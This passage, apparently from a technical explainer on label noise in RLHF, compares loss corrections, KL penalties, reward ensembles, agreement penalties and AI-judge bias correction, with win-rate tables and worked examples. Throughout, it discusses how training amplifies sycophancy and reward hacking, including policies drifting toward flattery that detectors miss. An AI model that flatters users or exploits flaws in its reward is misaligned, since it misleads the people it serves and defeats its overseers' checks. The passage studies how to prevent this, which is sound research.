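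&= \frac{\big((1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big)\,L_+}{1-2\varepsilon} \\
&= L_+
\end{aligned}$$

With a loss corrected for label errors, training on noisy labels has the same average loss as training on correct ones, provided that the errors are random and the developer knows their rate. In practice, developers have to estimate the rate by trying several values. The correction can't restore the information lost to wrong labels, so the policy still needs more labels to be as accurate as one trained on correct labels.

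The correction fails on systematic errors and can amplify them. If a share $q$ of labels favours an answer, the corrected loss trains towards a share of $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon$ set to 20%, a 60% preference for flattery becomes 67%. In the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.1, this raises the share of flattering answers from 93.5% to 99.6%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared these losses with a new one of their own. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, and GPT-5 compared the answers with those of the SFT model. The columns give win rates after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the original labels:

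| Loss | Dialogue, 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| New loss | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Label smoothing made little difference, while robust DPO removed most of the damage from added label flips. But even with no added flips, robust DPO gained 13.7 points on summaries, more than DPO lost when 20% of the labels were flipped. Errors already in the original labels may explain some of that gain, but the corrected loss may also have helped in other ways, such as by moving the policy further from the starting model.

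The new loss maximises the probability of the *noisy* labels, which it calculates from the model's own preference using the formula for random flips. It gives almost no weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's preference. The researchers prove that overestimating the error rate does no harm, but the proof assumes that everyone would agree on every pair if nobody made mistakes. If people really are split 80 to 20 and every label is correct, setting the assumed error rate to 20% makes the loss treat the minority's labels as mistakes and train the model towards certainty in the majority's choice.

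Xu and colleagues designed a loss for error rates that vary from pair to pair. A small classifier estimates each pair's error rate from the lengths of the answers, their probability under the policy and the gap between their scores. Training alternates between this classifier and the policy. If the estimated error rate is above 50%, the loss favours the answer that the label rejected. These are win rates against the SFT model on UltraFeedback:

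| Loss | Llama-3.1-8B, 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Mistral-7B, 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.9 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| Robust DPO | 59.8 | 55.9 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' loss | 65.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

The test suits the method unusually well because another classifier, using similar features, selected the labels to flip, so the errors followed the kind of pattern the method is meant to detect. Real biases could be harder to detect. The method uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference in length, but not which answer is longer. It can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that raters favour the longer answer.

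### Limiting optimisation

Developers can also accept that the reward is flawed and limit how far the policy follows it, usually with a stronger KL penalty. A stronger penalty generally didn't help in *Impact of Preference Noise*, but it was necessary in the weak-supervisor experiment. When Ye and colleagues replaced half of the supervisor's comparisons with correct ones, a weaker penalty did less harm than before.

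The results probably conflict because the errors were of different kinds. Those in *Impact of Preference Noise* favoured no particular type of answer, while the weak supervisor's mistakes were mostly systematic. A strong penalty limits how far the model moves towards the answers the labels favour, which helps when those answers are wrong and hurts when they are right. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

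Real datasets contain both kinds of error, and the same β has to be used for both. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models is done without it. Its examples include rule-based rewards, so they don't show that the penalty is unnecessary with rewards learned from people.

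A more pessimistic reward model can reduce the need for a KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty made training work much better with the original reward model, but made it work worse with the pessimistic one.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested keeping the penalty but periodically replacing the starting model with the current policy. This worked better than keeping β fixed or lowering it during training. In theory, though, the policy after three stages is the same as one trained with a third of the original β. Resets may keep the policy closer to answers that the reward model can score reliably, but they still amplify any bias in its scores.

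Early stopping works much like a KL penalty, but it is hard to know when to stop. Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw an ordinary reward model's accuracy peak after about 4,500 steps and then fall. On the original validation labels, its peak was higher than that of the reward models trained on repaired labels, but not after GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set. A developer who relies on noisy validation labels may therefore choose the model that best learned the noise. Validation labels can catch a systematic error only if they come from people or tests that don't share the bias.

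**Reward ensembles** combine the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them or lowering the score when they disagree. They help most with unusual answers, where the models' scores differ. They can't correct a bias that all the models learned from the same raters. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that ensembles also take a lot of computing power, because developers have to train and run several large models. They instead build one reward model from a small number of factors and estimate its uncertainty. They aim to make the model rely less on superficial cues such as length and style, and they report less overoptimisation. However, if raters consistently reward flattery, it is one of the best predictors of their choices, and the labels don't identify it as superficial.

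**An agreement penalty** targets one systematic error. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when an answer endorses the user's false belief. They prove that this makes the smallest change to the policy, measured by KL divergence, that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

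The penalty needs a reliable detector. In the flattery example, a penalty of 0.405 exactly cancels the reward for flattery, so with a perfect detector flattery stays at 20% of answers. Flattering answers that the detector misses keep their advantage. With β at 0.1, training raises flattery to 49% if the detector misses 5% of flattering answers, and to 82% if it misses 30%. Strong optimisation shifts the policy towards the kinds of flattery that the detector can't recognise, so developers may need to combine the penalty with a larger β.

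### AI feedback and written rubrics

AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model. This reduces random error, since a model doesn't get tired or click the wrong button, and it makes large datasets affordable. But when one model judges every comparison, any bias it has affects the whole dataset. Frankel and colleagues list verbosity and sycophancy among the known biases of such judges, and these are also two of the main biases of human raters. They add that training a model on its own judgements can stall its improvement or make it worse.

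A written rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions. For the Statue of Liberty prompt, these might be whether the answer names Bartholdi as the sculptor, credits Eiffel only with the iron frame, and avoids other false claims. This should make labels more consistent, and directing attention to the facts can reduce a bias towards confident or lengthy answers. A rubric also makes the standard public, so experts can correct it once instead of correcting thousands of labels. But the judge can still get an individual question wrong, and the reward doesn't depend on anything the rubric leaves out. If the rubric doesn't mention length, for example, the policy can add paragraphs until every point is covered.

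A small set of human labels can correct some of an AI judge's bias. Suppose a judge labels 100,000 pairs that each contain one flattering answer, and chooses that answer in 60% of them. People then label 1,000 of the same pairs and choose the flattering answer in 40%, while the judge chose it in 60% of that sample. Subtracting the 20-point difference from the judge's rate on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 40%. With only 1,000 human labels, this estimate could easily be off by 4 points, and having the judge label more pairs would hardly improve it.

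Frankel and colleagues apply the same idea to training, but make only part of the correction when human labels are scarce. When AI labels are plentiful, the best share of the correction to apply is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S$ is the variation in the human labels that the judge's labels don't predict. A large bias or many human labels bring $a^*$ close to 1, which is a full correction. If the judge is nearly unbiased, $a^*$ is close to 0 and training relies mostly on the AI labels. In experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters, this gave better results than earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label. The correction removes only the difference between the judge and the people, so if both prefer flattery, the trained model will too.
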